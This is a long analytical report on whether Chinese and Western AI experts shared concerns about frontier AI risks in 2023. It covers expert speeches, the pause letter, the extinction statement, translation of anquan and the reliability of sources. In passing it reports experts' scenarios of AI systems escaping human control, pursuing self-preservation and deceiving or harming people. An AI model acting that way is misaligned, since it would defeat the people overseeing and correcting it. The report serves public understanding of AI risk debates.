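# Did Chinese and Western experts share concerns about frontier AI risks in 2023?

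## The question in 2023 and the terms it depends on

Frontier AI risks are the large-scale harms that the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems might cause, for example by helping someone make biological weapons or by becoming impossible to correct or switch off. Some leading Western computer scientists had warned of such harms for years, and their warnings reached a wide audience after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. The United States and China lead in AI development, so international efforts to limit these risks would achieve little unless influential people in both countries took them seriously. In 2023, observers disagreed about whether influential people in China took them seriously.

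Kwan Yee Ng, a programme manager at the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, recalled in Carnegie Council's podcast *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) that some influential voices had treated AI as a zero-sum contest between China and the West. They had argued that China did not care about the risks or was unlikely to act on them. She named nobody, and two well-known arguments from 2023 were somewhat different, in that they concerned competition rather than China's attitude to the risks. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, opposed a six-month pause in AI development because it would "simply benefit China", as Fortune (2023) reported in April. The investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance the single greatest risk of AI in an essay that Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes. He ended it with the words "We win, they lose", according to Fortune's *Marc Andreessen blasts AI moral panic*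 (2023). Andreessen thought the fear of murderous machines baseless, so he had little reason to care whether China shared it.

Others said that the sceptics had not looked. *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024), published by Sixth Tone, an English-language outlet in Shanghai, criticised the belief abroad that China was uninterested in AI risks and pointed to leading Chinese scientists who were already warning of them. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment in Washington, was more careful about the timing. He wrote in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (2024) that for most of the preceding five years it had been unclear whether Chinese scientists or policymakers shared the concern about extreme risks, but by August 2024 he saw mounting evidence that they did.

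China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) later took a third position. It called the convergence "imagined" because the Chinese state uses the phrase "AI safety" for political censorship, among other things. If that is right, both earlier camps were asking a badly framed question, since two people can both care about "AI safety" and mean different things by it.

### The main terms

This report uses the definition of "frontier AI" in *The State of AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI's second survey of the field (Zhou, Ng and Tse, 2024), which took its scope from the British AI Safety Summit of November 2023. The term covers highly capable general-purpose models and narrow systems with dangerous uses, such as models for bioengineering. It includes GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, but not the older GPT-3, which is less capable. It also excludes AlphaFold, which predicts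 the shapes of proteins, because the survey classes it as narrow and low in risk. The survey leaves out autonomous weapons. The threshold rises as the technology improves, so a frontier model of 2023 is unremarkable today.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, but usage varies. Sixth Tone reserves the term for systems more intelligent than humans. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes a group of American senators who conceded in 2024 that nobody agreed on a definition. The usual Chinese term, 通用人工智能, literally means "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so a Chinese city's plan to promote "AGI" may refer to something more modest than an artificial mind.

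Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the US Senate in 2023 that this could happen if someone gives a system a goal that includes or implies its own continued operation, the goal contains a loophole, and the system is powerful enough to exploit it. Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, used the phrase differently in 2022, when he said that people had already lost control of machines of quite rudimentary intelligence, according to the essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*. He was talking about how difficult it is to govern the behaviour of present-day neural networks. A count of Chinese experts who mention "loss of control" would include him, although his worry in that speech differed from Bengio's.

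Existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Losing control of an AI system could lead to either, as could an engineered pandemic, but a system could also escape control and do only limited damage. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. This definition does not specify whose intentions count, and the same training methods can teach a model to refuse to help make a nerve agent or to refuse to answer a question about Taiwan.

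### One Chinese word for safety and security

Chinese has a single word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. In English discussions of AI, safety usually means preventing harm that a system does, through accident or misuse, while security means protecting the system from attackers.

For years Chinese leaders have repeated a sentence calling on the country to ensure that AI is *anquan*, reliable and controllable. *Anquan* can be translated as "safe", in which case the leaders seem to be asking engineers to keep machines from getting out of control, or as "secure", in which case they seem to want AI that no foreign power can subvert or cut off. Sheehan translates it as "safe/secure" and judges from the context that the leaders had national security and sovereign control in mind. A reader who saw only "safe" could take the sentence as proof that the leaders agreed with Bengio.

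Professional translators disagree about longer texts too. In October 2023 TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, published a draft standard for chatbots and similar services. The committee's own English title uses "security requirements". Translators for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, chose "safety" for their version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), explaining in a note that the standard deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems and much less with deliberate sabotage. Neither word conveys a third sense of *anquan* found in the standard, content security, which is the regulatory aim of keeping illegal or politically forbidden material out of a model's answers. Some of the 31 risks the standard lists, such as algorithmic bias and leaks of personal data, would appear on any Western list,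 but others concern what a chatbot may say about China's political system and history. A company must also blacklist any source of training data in which more than 5 per cent of the material is "illegal and unhealthy information".

China Media Project bases its case on standards that the Chinese internet regulator issued in March 2025, which list 31 main risks, with violations of "core socialist values" first. Ten of the 17 companies that had signed a Chinese pledge on AI *anquan* a few months earlier contributed to the standards, and China Media Project infers from this that the pledge also puts political security first. This is good evidence about how regulators use the word and fair evidence about how the companies use it. It is much weaker evidence about what a computer scientist means when writing of human extinction, because the scientist has named the hazard and the meaning doesn't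 depend on the ambiguous word *anquan*.

The practical rule is therefore to look for the named hazard and give the word itself little weight. Where the context does not settle the meaning, Sheehan writes "safety/security", as do Zhou and colleagues. Triolo and Stix had earlier done the same in *Chinese Thinking on AI Security in Comparative Context*, when they discussed a paper from a Chinese government think tank. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, also asks for precision, but he told Sixth Tone that the two kinds of work can support each other. His example was the algorithm register that China introduced in March 2022, which he thought regulators could one day use for AGI.

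### Four levels of convergence

"Sharing a concern" can mean several things, and much of the quarrel over China comes from people who have different ones in mind. The following scale is this reference's own yardstick:

1. Experts name the same risks.
2. They give those risks similar weight, judging them about equally likely, grave and near.
3. They recommend the same measures.
4. They, or the institutions they lead or advise, act on those measures.

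Each step requires more than the one before. Someone can name a risk in a speech, but acting on it takes money and staff, and sometimes means delaying a product.

Experts can agree that a risk exists but give it different weight, as two Chinese scientists, Gao Wen and Andrew Yao, do. Gao directs a major AI laboratory and is the only scientist to have led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the top leadership of the Communist Party. Yao, of Tsinghua University, holds the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Both have publicly warned of catastrophe from advanced AI, but they differ, mostly over how soon they expect it. Sheehan reports that at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, Gao described AGI as a distant possibility while Yao called for an urgent shift of research towards safety. Yet Gao had written in Party newspapers in late 2023 that AGI could lead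 to the extinction of humanity, as Zhou and colleagues note. Opinion in the West was also divided, and Bengio and Andreessen were much further apart than Gao and Yao. Comparing "Chinese" with "Western" opinion therefore means comparing two ranges of views.

### The experts and their institutions

"Experts" here means technical researchers, leaders of laboratories, and policy scholars who advise governments. Wasil and Durgin also included serving politicians, whose statements need separate treatment because they commit a state in a way that a professor's do not. Professors matter more in China than an American reader might expect. According to Sheehan, company executives dominate the debate in Washington, but in China academics fill most of the government's advisory bodies and business leaders are less eager or able to shape policy in public.

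Four institutions recur:

- The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) is a state-backed nonprofit laboratory, founded in 2018, which built some of China's first large language models and holds a leading annual conference.
- Tsinghua University, in Beijing, is one of the country's top two universities, and the home of Yao, Zhang Bo and the technology policy scholar Xue Lan.
- The Chinese Academy of Sciences is the national research academy, where Zeng Yi directs a centre for AI ethics and governance.
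- Concordia AI is a social enterprise in Beijing that works on AI safety and governance.

*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* gives a sensible account of how far to trust what Chinese experts say in public. Prudent people do not contradict the Party, and a prominent figure may sometimes repeat a message on instruction, but scholars have considerable room to speak where the leadership has not settled its view. The essay argues that talk of AI risk is unlikely to be a show for foreigners, because most of the speeches it cites were given in Chinese to Chinese audiences and were not promoted abroad. It suggests that vanity is a more plausible motive in some cases, since such warnings let a scientist pose as one of the world's farsighted few. Money can play a part as well, and Zhang Bo is also chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells safeguards for AI systems.

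Much of what English readers know about the Chinese debate comes from Concordia AI, so its own interests call for caution. Its newsletter *AI Safety in China #1* describes the organisation as independent, without government funding, and lists promoting international cooperation among its aims. Zhou and colleagues disclose that Concordia AI has taken consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, and say that none of this work concerned their survey. Concordia AI also takes part in the events it reports on. It co-hosted a forum on AI safety at BAAI's 2023 conference, attended the British summit, and has a seat on the safety committee of China's AI industry alliance.

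An organisation with that mission has a reason to find agreement. Its survey still includes much evidence against agreement, including how little Chinese laboratories had done about frontier risks. Its lists of papers and speeches are probably more reliable than its conclusions, such as its claim of a "growing convergence of views" among major powers. Readers could also count Concordia AI twice as a source, because Sixth Tone's article draws on one of its reports and quotes Ng, and the Carnegie Council podcast is an interview with Ng and her chief executive.

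### Before 2023

A few leading Chinese experts voiced worries about advanced AI from about 2016, but they were exceptions. Some of the early writing was more curious than alarmed. In 2015, Huang Tiejun, who later led BAAI, published an article on machines that might surpass the human brain. He was hopeful, though unsure whether people would meet "angels or devils". The philosopher Zhao Tingyang, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wrote a long essay on the dangers of superintelligence. Ding translated it into English in *The Bostrom of China* and compared Zhao with Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who had made the subject famous, though Ding had only recently heard of Zhao.

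OpenAI's release of the language model GPT-3 in 2020 drew in more academics. Yao began to mention safety in talks around then. In 2021 Gao, Huang and five colleagues published a paper on the risks of AGI and technical defences against them. They identified three sources of danger: uninterpretable models, failures in algorithms and hardware, and uncontrollable machine "consciousness". They wrote that if AI reached an "intelligence explosion", in which a system improves itself repeatedly until it far surpasses people, the result would "inevitably be catastrophic" without sufficient countermeasures. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* finds the paper meandering and in places confused. For instance, "consciousness" means a humanlike way of learning in one passage and the evasion of human control in another. The essay also says, however, that the three sources of danger roughly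 match earlier Western classifications.

Only a few people were part of this conversation at the time. Before 2023, neither of China's two main AI conferences, the World AI Conference in Shanghai and BAAI's in Beijing, had held a dedicated discussion of frontier risks, and the country's first AI regulations dealt with recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

### The events of 2023

Most of the dates below come from MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by an American institute that campaigns for international limits on AI. Two of the October entries come from CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4*. Most of the rest come from Sheehan and from Zhou and colleagues.

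- 22 March: An open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, calls for a pause in giant AI experiments.
- 30 May: The Center for AI Safety, in San Francisco, publishes a short statement on the risk of extinction from AI.
- June: BAAI's conference devotes a full day to frontier AI safety.
- July: China issues interim rules for generative AI services.
- 18 July: The United Nations Security Council holds a briefing on AI.
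- 11 October: TC260 publishes its draft standard on the *anquan* of generative AI.
- October: Chinese and Western scientists hold the first International Dialogue on AI Safety, near Oxford.
- October: Bengio, Yao, Xue and others publish a joint paper on managing AI risks.
- October: President Xi Jinping announces China's Global AI Governance Initiative.
- 23 October: Concordia AI publishes its first survey of AI safety in China.
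- 1–2 November: China and the United States sign the Bletchley Declaration at the British AI Safety Summit.
- November: Xi and President Joe Biden agree to open government talks on AI.

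## What experts in each country said in public

Experts' public statements are the most direct evidence of what worried them. In 2024 Akash Wasil of Georgetown University and the independent researcher Tim Durgin collected such statements from China and the United States about extreme AI risks. Their paper is the best-known comparison of this kind, but it is easy to read too much into it.

### A comparison of Chinese and American quotations

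Wasil and Durgin first searched for the usual Chinese term for AGI in simplified characters, then added terms they came across, such as the Chinese for "existential risk" and "alignment". They prioritized government officials and people at leading academic institutions who regularly advise the government. Durgin, who is fluent in Chinese, translated material that had no English version. For the United States, they looked mainly for statements by policymakers and testimony to bodies such as Congress.

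Researchers who compared Chinese and American material concluded that experts in both countries feared AGI, systems that escape human control, and an intelligence explosion. Most of the differences they noticed concerned government. The Chinese material also dealt with speech that the Party forbids. Under one standard, companies were to suspend a user who entered three illegal or "unhealthy" prompts in a row, or five in a day. The American material had more on the new US AI Safety Institute, which had no Chinese counterpart at the time.

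The quotations support only part of this. The Chinese list includes the warning about an intelligence explosion from the 2021 paper by Gao, Huang and colleagues, but none of the five American quotations on safety mentions one. The Chinese list also includes a 2020 passage by Fang Binxing, a network security specialist at Guangzhou University, who wrote that AI systems might come to defend their own "right to survive" and harm people in doing so. That is close to Bengio's account of how people could lose control. Wasil and Durgin credit top Chinese scientists with the phrase about systems that can "self-replicate or self-modify", but it comes from a cybersecurity standard. A group of American senators worries about AI-assisted biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear weapons, but none of the Chinese quotations mentions AI helping anyone to build a weapon.

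The design of the search matters more than these slips. Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks or security threats, and they say they did not try to describe the debate over how likely such risks are. Their search would have found a similar number of quotations whether a tenth or nine-tenths of Chinese AI scientists were worried. It can prove that some senior people were concerned, which was worth proving to anyone who denied it, but it can't show how common the concern was. Wasil and Durgin write that "some influential minority" of Chinese scholars had voiced existential fears, but their method can't confirm that these scholars were a minority.

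The paper is also weak evidence about 2023 in particular. Of its seven Chinese quotations on safety, one dates from 2020, one from 2021 and three from a standard issued in 2024. Only two are dated 2023, and one of those dates is doubtful because MIRI dates a very similar passage from the same web page to March 2024. The only technical experts quoted on safety in the American list are Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and Bengio, who works in Montreal, not the United States. The others are members of Congress, so the paper mostly compares Chinese scientists and one Chinese standard with American politicians.

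### What Chinese experts said in 2023

The speeches and interviews of 2023 are better evidence for that year, especially when one knows who was listening.

Zeng Yi was the most outspoken. In an interview published in the Shanghai daily *Wen Hui Bao* on 12 May, he explained why he had backed the call for a six-month pause (Shen, 2023). He said the technology was moving so fast that a potential risk could become a real one within weeks. Companies were all building large models, he said, but few explained how they would guard against the dangers. He doubted that six months would be enough, but thought it far better than making no preparations. He considered AI as important a threat as climate change, and possibly a more urgent one.

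The UN Security Council (2023) held its first formal meeting on AI on 18 July and invited two outside experts, Zeng and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. According to the United Nations' *Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the meeting, Clark warned that without public investment the world might hand its future to a narrow set of private companies. Zeng saw a risk of human extinction in the near term, because people had found no way to stop AI from exploiting human weaknesses, and in the long term, because nobody had given a superintelligence a practical reason to protect humanity. He thought finding one might take decades. Concordia AI reported that he asked the Council to set up a working group on AI and wanted humans to keep the final decision on nuclear weapons. Zeng (2023) also called for the United Nations to take the central role in *AI for the good of international peace and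 security*, which the Chinese newspaper Global Times published the day after the meeting.

Business leaders spoke more guardedly. Robin Li, the chief executive of the search company Baidu, devoted most of a speech at the Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing on 26 May to the benefits of large models, but he also said that people must avoid losing control of advanced AI. Concordia AI knew of no earlier public reference to loss of control by the head of a major Chinese technology company. Li wanted countries with advanced AI to agree on rules, but he added that one had to get to the card table first to have a say in them, which was also a reason for Baidu to build faster.

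The debate at BAAI's conference on 10 June went much deeper, before a largely technical audience. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, explained why he now expected superintelligence sooner than he had before. Yao and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, discussed how an AI system could take everyone's interests into account and how countries might cooperate before an arms race over AGI began. Russell's main worry at the time was the seemingly unrestrained competition among technology companies, according to Wallstreetcn's *"Turing Award winner" Yao Qizhi talks with Stuart Russell* (2023). Huang Tiejun spoke about how hard it is to control something more intelligent than its makers. He argued that people knew too little about how to build safe AI to close the discussion yet.

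Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who now directs an AI institute at Tsinghua, is harder to classify. On 8 June he hosted a public conversation about the risks of AI with Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, and David Krueger of Cambridge (Tsinghua AIR, *Max Tegmark & Professor David Krueger Discuss the Impact and Risks*, 2023). On 27 June he sounded enthusiastic about AI on a panel at the World Economic Forum's summer meeting in Tianjin. Tsinghua AIR (2023) reports that he called ChatGPT the first software to pass the Turing test and generative AI a possible path to AGI, and that he was pleased that nearly a hundred new Chinese companies had entered the field in about six months.

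Yet in the magazine *Internet Weekly*, in the same year, Zhang compared technology to nuclear technology and said that, given the choice, it might have been best for humankind never to discover uranium and radium. Wasil and Durgin present this as a remark about AI. In the passage they quote, Zhang does not explain how AI would do the damage, so it is unclear which risk he had in mind. He was more specific in late November. He suggested that 10 per cent of capital for AI should go to safety, while Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China who had just founded an AI company, suggested devoting a fifth of researchers to it, according to Sixth Tone. Lee had previously talked mostly about deepfakes and bias.

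By the end of the year such warnings had reached officials. In November and December, Gao Wen published articles in newspapers under the Central Party School, which trains officials, and the Party's Publicity Department. Gao raised the possibility of extinction and called for AI that is controllable and aligned. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, spoke about AGI to delegates of the national political advisory body. *The State of AI Safety in China* dates his speech only to the months before May 2024, so he may not have given it in 2023. He proposed giving machines a value system and a cognitive structure, which he described as a "heart", so that they would share human norms. He spoke about the risk of losing control, but also about paths to AGI and China's advantages in the race for it, so the delegates could have come away wanting more safety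 research, more AGI research, or both.

### Testimony to the US Senate

In late July 2023 Amodei submitted testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, which also heard from Bengio. Amodei put existential risk at the far end of a range of problems, as a concern about whether a very powerful AI "without appropriate safeguards" could threaten humanity as a whole. He said that highly autonomous systems could be misused or make catastrophic mistakes. Amodei, an American chief executive, used more conditional wording than Zeng, a researcher at a Chinese state academy, had used at the Security Council a few days earlier.

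Bengio told the senators that loss of control could become possible "in as little as a few years" and that people might get only a few chances to align a superhuman system correctly. Waiting for failures and then fixing them, the usual approach in software, could therefore be extremely harmful. Zeng agreed that people did not know how to make a superintelligence safe. Neither Zeng nor Bengio claimed that the worst outcome was certain.

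Expectations about timing varied more. Huang has expected AGI in about 2045 since 2015, according to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*. He and Bengio differed mainly on timing, as did Gao and Yao. On the scale set out earlier, experts in both countries named loss of control as a risk in 2023, but their statements do not show that they gave it the same weight.

Chinese and Western experts had less common ground on weapons. American discussions of AI risk often dealt with engineered pathogens, but Chinese experts were only starting to write about them. Zhang Weiwen, who directs a biosafety centre at Tianjin University, said in October 2023 that China needed to train people to manage the combined risks of AI and synthetic biology. *The State of AI Safety in China* counts him among the first Chinese experts to take up the subject. A year earlier, Zhang Bo had dismissed the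 idea that people would misuse AI to create weapons, though he already regarded fraud with deepfakes as a serious problem.

Some of the Chinese speakers also understood the cause of the danger differently. Bengio was worried about a badly specified goal, which can be dangerous even in a machine that isn't conscious. Zhang Bo has warned of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops "subjective consciousness". *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* suggests that he probably means long-term goals, strategic planning and a system's awareness of its own situation, which would put him close to Bengio. If he means consciousness in the ordinary sense, their views differ, because an engineer could then regard an unconscious system as safe. Zeng often focuses on how humans behave. In a passage that Wasil and Durgin quote, he asks why a superintelligence should be kind to humans if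 humans are unkind to other forms of life, and says that the main obstacle to living together is humans, not AI.

### Bottom-line thinking

Several leading Chinese experts used the term *dixian siwei* (底线思维), or bottom-line thinking, to argue for caution about AI. It means working out the worst that could happen and preparing for it while trying for the best result. Xi Jinping has used the phrase for years about dangers to the economy, social order and the Party's rule, so an expert who applies it to AI is asking officials to plan for AI that humans can't control as they would for a financial crisis.

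Concordia AI's first survey compares the idea with the precautionary principle in EU policymaking, according to the summary in *New report on the state of AI safety in China*. The precautionary principle, as usually stated, holds that authorities need not wait for scientific proof before they take protective measures against a threat of serious harm. Both ideas allow a government to act on a danger that nobody has yet demonstrated, such as the danger from superintelligence.

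The precautionary principle and bottom-line thinking require different things. The precautionary principle appears in the EU's treaties, and a regulator can use it to justify keeping a product off the market until the evidence improves. Bottom-line thinking is a habit of planning for the worst case. A ministry could follow it by writing emergency plans while AI companies continued at full speed. It does not settle who must prove that a system is safe, or which worst case to plan for. A computer scientist may have extinction in mind, while a Party official may be thinking of unrest that a chatbot helped to stir up.

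The survey calls bottom-line thinking a "unique contribution" to the discussion of AI risks. That seems overstated, since planning for the worst is a familiar idea everywhere. The American congressman Don Beyer argued similarly in 2024 that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of the end of humanity deserved attention because "one in a 1000 happens". The term "bottom-line thinking" is probably most useful inside China, where experts can use it to raise an alarming subject in the leadership's own vocabulary.

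### The sceptics

Zeng and Russell both worried about AI, although they thought large language models were overrated. Their concerns were partly about systems that did not yet exist. Zeng told the Security Council that present systems only process information and have no real understanding, however intelligent they seem. He saw this as a further reason for caution, since such systems cannot be trusted as responsible agents when people make decisions. Russell made a similar point in Beijing. According to Wallstreetcn, he argued that ChatGPT and GPT-4 do not really answer questions, because they do not understand the world.

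Zhang Bo came closer to ordinary scepticism. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2023, he said that a year earlier he had asked a laboratory version of ChatGPT for the words of Tsinghua's school song. It made them up, and kept doing so even though he typed in the correct words and asked again several times. Wen Hui Bao's *浪潮翻涌，握住未来发展“金钥匙”* (2023) reports that he concluded from this that the results are unpredictable and that the model does not correct its mistakes even when someone points them out. He still saw "sparks" of AGI in ChatGPT, because it could converse like a person and handle many kinds of task, whereas older systems each did one task in a limited field. He wanted researchers to find out how the models work inside. In December he was a guest at a forum on frontier AI safety that Concordia AI chaired, so he evidently thought the subject worth discussing.

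Many other experts were more interested in other problems. The World Economic Forum's *Asia's Generative AI Experts Call for Guardrails and Responsible Design* (2023), a summary of a discussion in Tianjin, named bias, transparency, predictability and users' competence as the biggest concerns. In August the Global Times reporter Ma (2023) began *第十一届互联网安全大会开幕,业内大咖谈AI时代“数字安全格局”*, a report on an internet security conference, by warning that generative AI might bring devastating disaster if it got out of control. The speakers Ma then quoted discussed more familiar problems, such as leaked data, false information and discriminatory algorithms.

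The international relations scholars Huang Rihan and Yao Haolong feared that generative AI would strengthen American dominance, help Western countries manipulate Chinese public opinion and expose government data. Their article on ChatGPT and national security, which Arcesati and Creemers discuss in *Chinese Assessments of AI*, also mentions crime, military uses and mass unemployment. Creemers concluded that Chinese policy gives priority to managing risks, especially those involving undesirable content or national security. He and Arcesati commented on only four translated documents, two of which report what officials said, so their evidence has the same weakness as Wasil and Durgin's, although their selection leans the other way. English readers' impressions of the Chinese debate therefore depend heavily on which documents are translated.

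Outright dismissal of existential risk is easier to find in the West. The best-known sceptic was Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, who had shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton. On 22 June 2023, LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell debated Bengio and Tegmark in Toronto on whether AI research poses an existential threat. The Hub (2023) had interviewed all four beforehand. LeCun thought that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers would make advanced AI safe gradually, as they had with aircraft engines. This challenges the weakest part of Bengio's argument, the assumption that a machine would acquire a survival goal. Bengio can answer that a machine needs no desire for power if staying in operation helps it reach some other goal.

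No Chinese scientist of comparable standing seems to have become known abroad for saying the same. Liu Shaoshan, of a robotics and AI institute in Shenzhen, gave a milder view after Hinton spoke in Shanghai in 2025. He told Global Times that AI has no consciousness or subjective feeling and does not yet have a mature way to evolve by itself. But translators and researchers had mostly been searching for warnings, and there was little interest abroad in finding a Chinese counterpart to LeCun, so the shortage of such figures in English is weak evidence that few exist.

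### How far Chinese public speech shows private belief

Chinese experts had been discussing AI risks in public for about two years by June 2025, but some American observers still doubted that there was any such debate. Thomas Mahnken, of a defence think tank in Washington, told a congressional hearing that month that he suspected "there is no parallel conversation going on in the PRC about all the risks" (quoted in *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*). There is a more serious doubt about whether the Chinese experts believed what they said.

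There are good reasons to discount some of what Chinese experts said in public, beyond their usual reluctance to contradict the Party. Editors at a Party newspaper print what they think their superiors will accept, so Gao's articles are at least as good evidence of what was permissible as of what he thought. China also had a national interest in urging caution in 2023. The proposed pause applied to systems more powerful than GPT-4, and most Chinese models were well behind the American ones, so the pause would have mainly held back American companies.

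How strongly these statements suggest sincere concern depends on who spoke, when and to whom. Zeng defended the pause to Chinese newspaper readers before he spoke at the United Nations, which makes it less likely that he was performing for foreigners. Gao had made his argument about catastrophe in a technical paper two years before the Party newspapers printed it, and Huang had been wondering about machines that surpass people since 2015, when the subject brought little political benefit. This doesn't prove that they were sincere, but it is hard to explain as obedience a belief that someone expressed early and maintained as circumstances changed. Robin Li's remark deserves less weight because it was a single comment in a speech about the promise of large models, with no similar history behind it.

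Public statements by Western experts also need some discounting, because commercial interests may have shaped them. Amodei runs a company that sells the technology he warns about, and he may gain from rules that his firm is well placed to follow. LeCun worked for a company that gave its models away and had reason to fear strict regulation. There is less reason to suspect that Americans spoke out of fear, since they can safely contradict their government.

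Chinese and Western experts also read the same things. Many Chinese researchers follow the discussion on X and other foreign platforms, and Tegmark appeared at Tsinghua and then in Toronto within two weeks. Similar phrasing is therefore weak evidence that the two groups reached the same conclusion independently. The same arguments may still have persuaded both, which is how scientists usually come to agree.

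### What they said in 2025 and 2026

Most of the people who warned in 2023 continued to do so. Yao said in June 2025 that sufficiently intelligent large models "will deceive people", and he called for attention to existential risks. In April 2026 Zeng said on a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders that nobody had a practical way to keep a superintelligence from causing catastrophe. On the same panel, Xue Lan complained that the many regional and bilateral agreements on AI were fragmented. MIRI quotes all three in its memo. It also quotes Xiao Qian, a security scholar at Tsinghua, who argued in April 2025 that China and the United States should rebuild trust to address existential risks.

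The memo is useful but shows less about expert opinion than its length suggests, because most of the entries are official statements. MIRI compiled it to demonstrate that China wants to coordinate. It includes only four individual experts, three of whom work at Tsinghua. Yao, Xue and Zeng all help to lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls China's self-described counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. MIRI says that all three have expressed concern about the deadly potential of superhuman AI, but the only words it quotes from Xue are about fragmented agreements. The memo is decent evidence that a few prominent people did not change their minds, but it offers little evidence about whether others joined them.

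According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, an expert at a leading Chinese national security think tank warned in late 2025 that people could lose control of AI and that great powers could misjudge each other because of it. Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a relative newcomer to the public debate, argues that safety and capability should advance at the same rate. He calls this the "AI-45° Law", after the line it would make on a graph. He introduced it soon after METR, an American group that tests AI models, published a similar graph. Tsinghua CISS, the university's centre for international security, has argued that China and the United States should include AI safety in high-level talks because AI problems in cyber operations or biological research could spread across borders.

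Interest extended beyond specialists. When Amodei published a long essay on the dangers of advanced AI in January 2026, the influential Chinese account AI Era summarized it earnestly the next day. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) finds that Chinese technology media receive such essays surprisingly well. Clark, who had sat beside Zeng at the Security Council, wrote that "China cares about the same safety risks as us", a sentence China Media Project quotes as an example of wishful thinking. The sentence fairly describes Zeng and Yao, but their speeches don't show what a whole country cares about, just as Bengio's testimony doesn't show what "the West" cares about.

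Later statements are also weaker evidence of private belief than those of 2023. In July 2026 Xi spoke of the need to forestall loss of control, and a Chinese expert who has repeated the phrase since then may simply be following the leadership. The details an expert adds are now better evidence, and they sometimes differ from Western proposals. Huang, who signed the call for a pause in 2023, said in mid-2025 that the right response to AI risk was to speed up defences. He argued that nobody should blunt a spear because it is too sharp when they could build a stronger shield. He also claimed that the 2023 letter was why GPT-5 had not yet appeared, which is hard to believe, since OpenAI had released several other major models in the meantime.

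Zeng's undated slides, *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, describe AI that evolves by itself and might change its own goals, or deceive and destroy people before they notice. He proposes going beyond preventing risks and working towards a symbiosis between humans and machines. The slides also present his group's research on brain-inspired networks that evolve.

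## Texts that Chinese and Western experts signed together

In 2023, Chinese and Western experts signed four texts together: an open letter, a one-sentence statement, a paper and a conference statement. Experts who sign the same text have at least accepted the same wording, while similar speeches can have different meanings. The demands in the four texts differed greatly, so it matters who signed which.

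### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Laboratories and independent experts were to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, so that any system that followed them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue.

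The institute phrased the worst dangers as questions, asking whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might replace them and whether they should risk losing control of their civilization. In the same passage, it asked about propaganda and the automation of fulfilling jobs. Someone who worried mostly about propaganda could sign in good conscience, so a signature is better evidence of support for a pause than of a belief in extreme risk.

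At least two Chinese experts, Zeng Yi and Huang Tiejun, signed the open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments". Both later discussed it in public, so their signatures are almost certainly genuine. Other names on the list are weaker evidence, since the Future of Life Institute counted 31,810 signatures and gives an address for people who think they were listed by mistake. *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023) presents a survey of Chinese opinion about the letter and mentions that some Chinese professionals signed it.

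### The statement on extinction

The second text, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* of 30 May, is a single sentence saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center said that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted experts to know how many others shared that concern.

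The statement calls for no particular measure and gives no probability, date or mechanism. But it identifies the hazard clearly, and the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war gives some indication of how serious the signatories considered it. The statement therefore reaches the second of the four levels of convergence, at least for those who signed it.

More than 370 people had signed by the next day. Three of them were Chinese, according to TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023): Zeng, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhan Xianyuan, an assistant professor at Tsinghua. The center kept the list open and asked signatories to confirm their identity by email. By October 2024 the list had four more people from organisations in mainland China:

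- Zhang Jianyi, a professor at the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute
- Qin Hongwei, a research director at the AI company SenseTime
- Cai Hengjin, a computer scientist at Wuhan University
- Brian Tse, the chief executive of Concordia AI

The list does not show when they signed. A broader definition of "Chinese" would add a few names, including three academics at Hong Kong universities and a scientist at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. The list does not give the scientist's work location.

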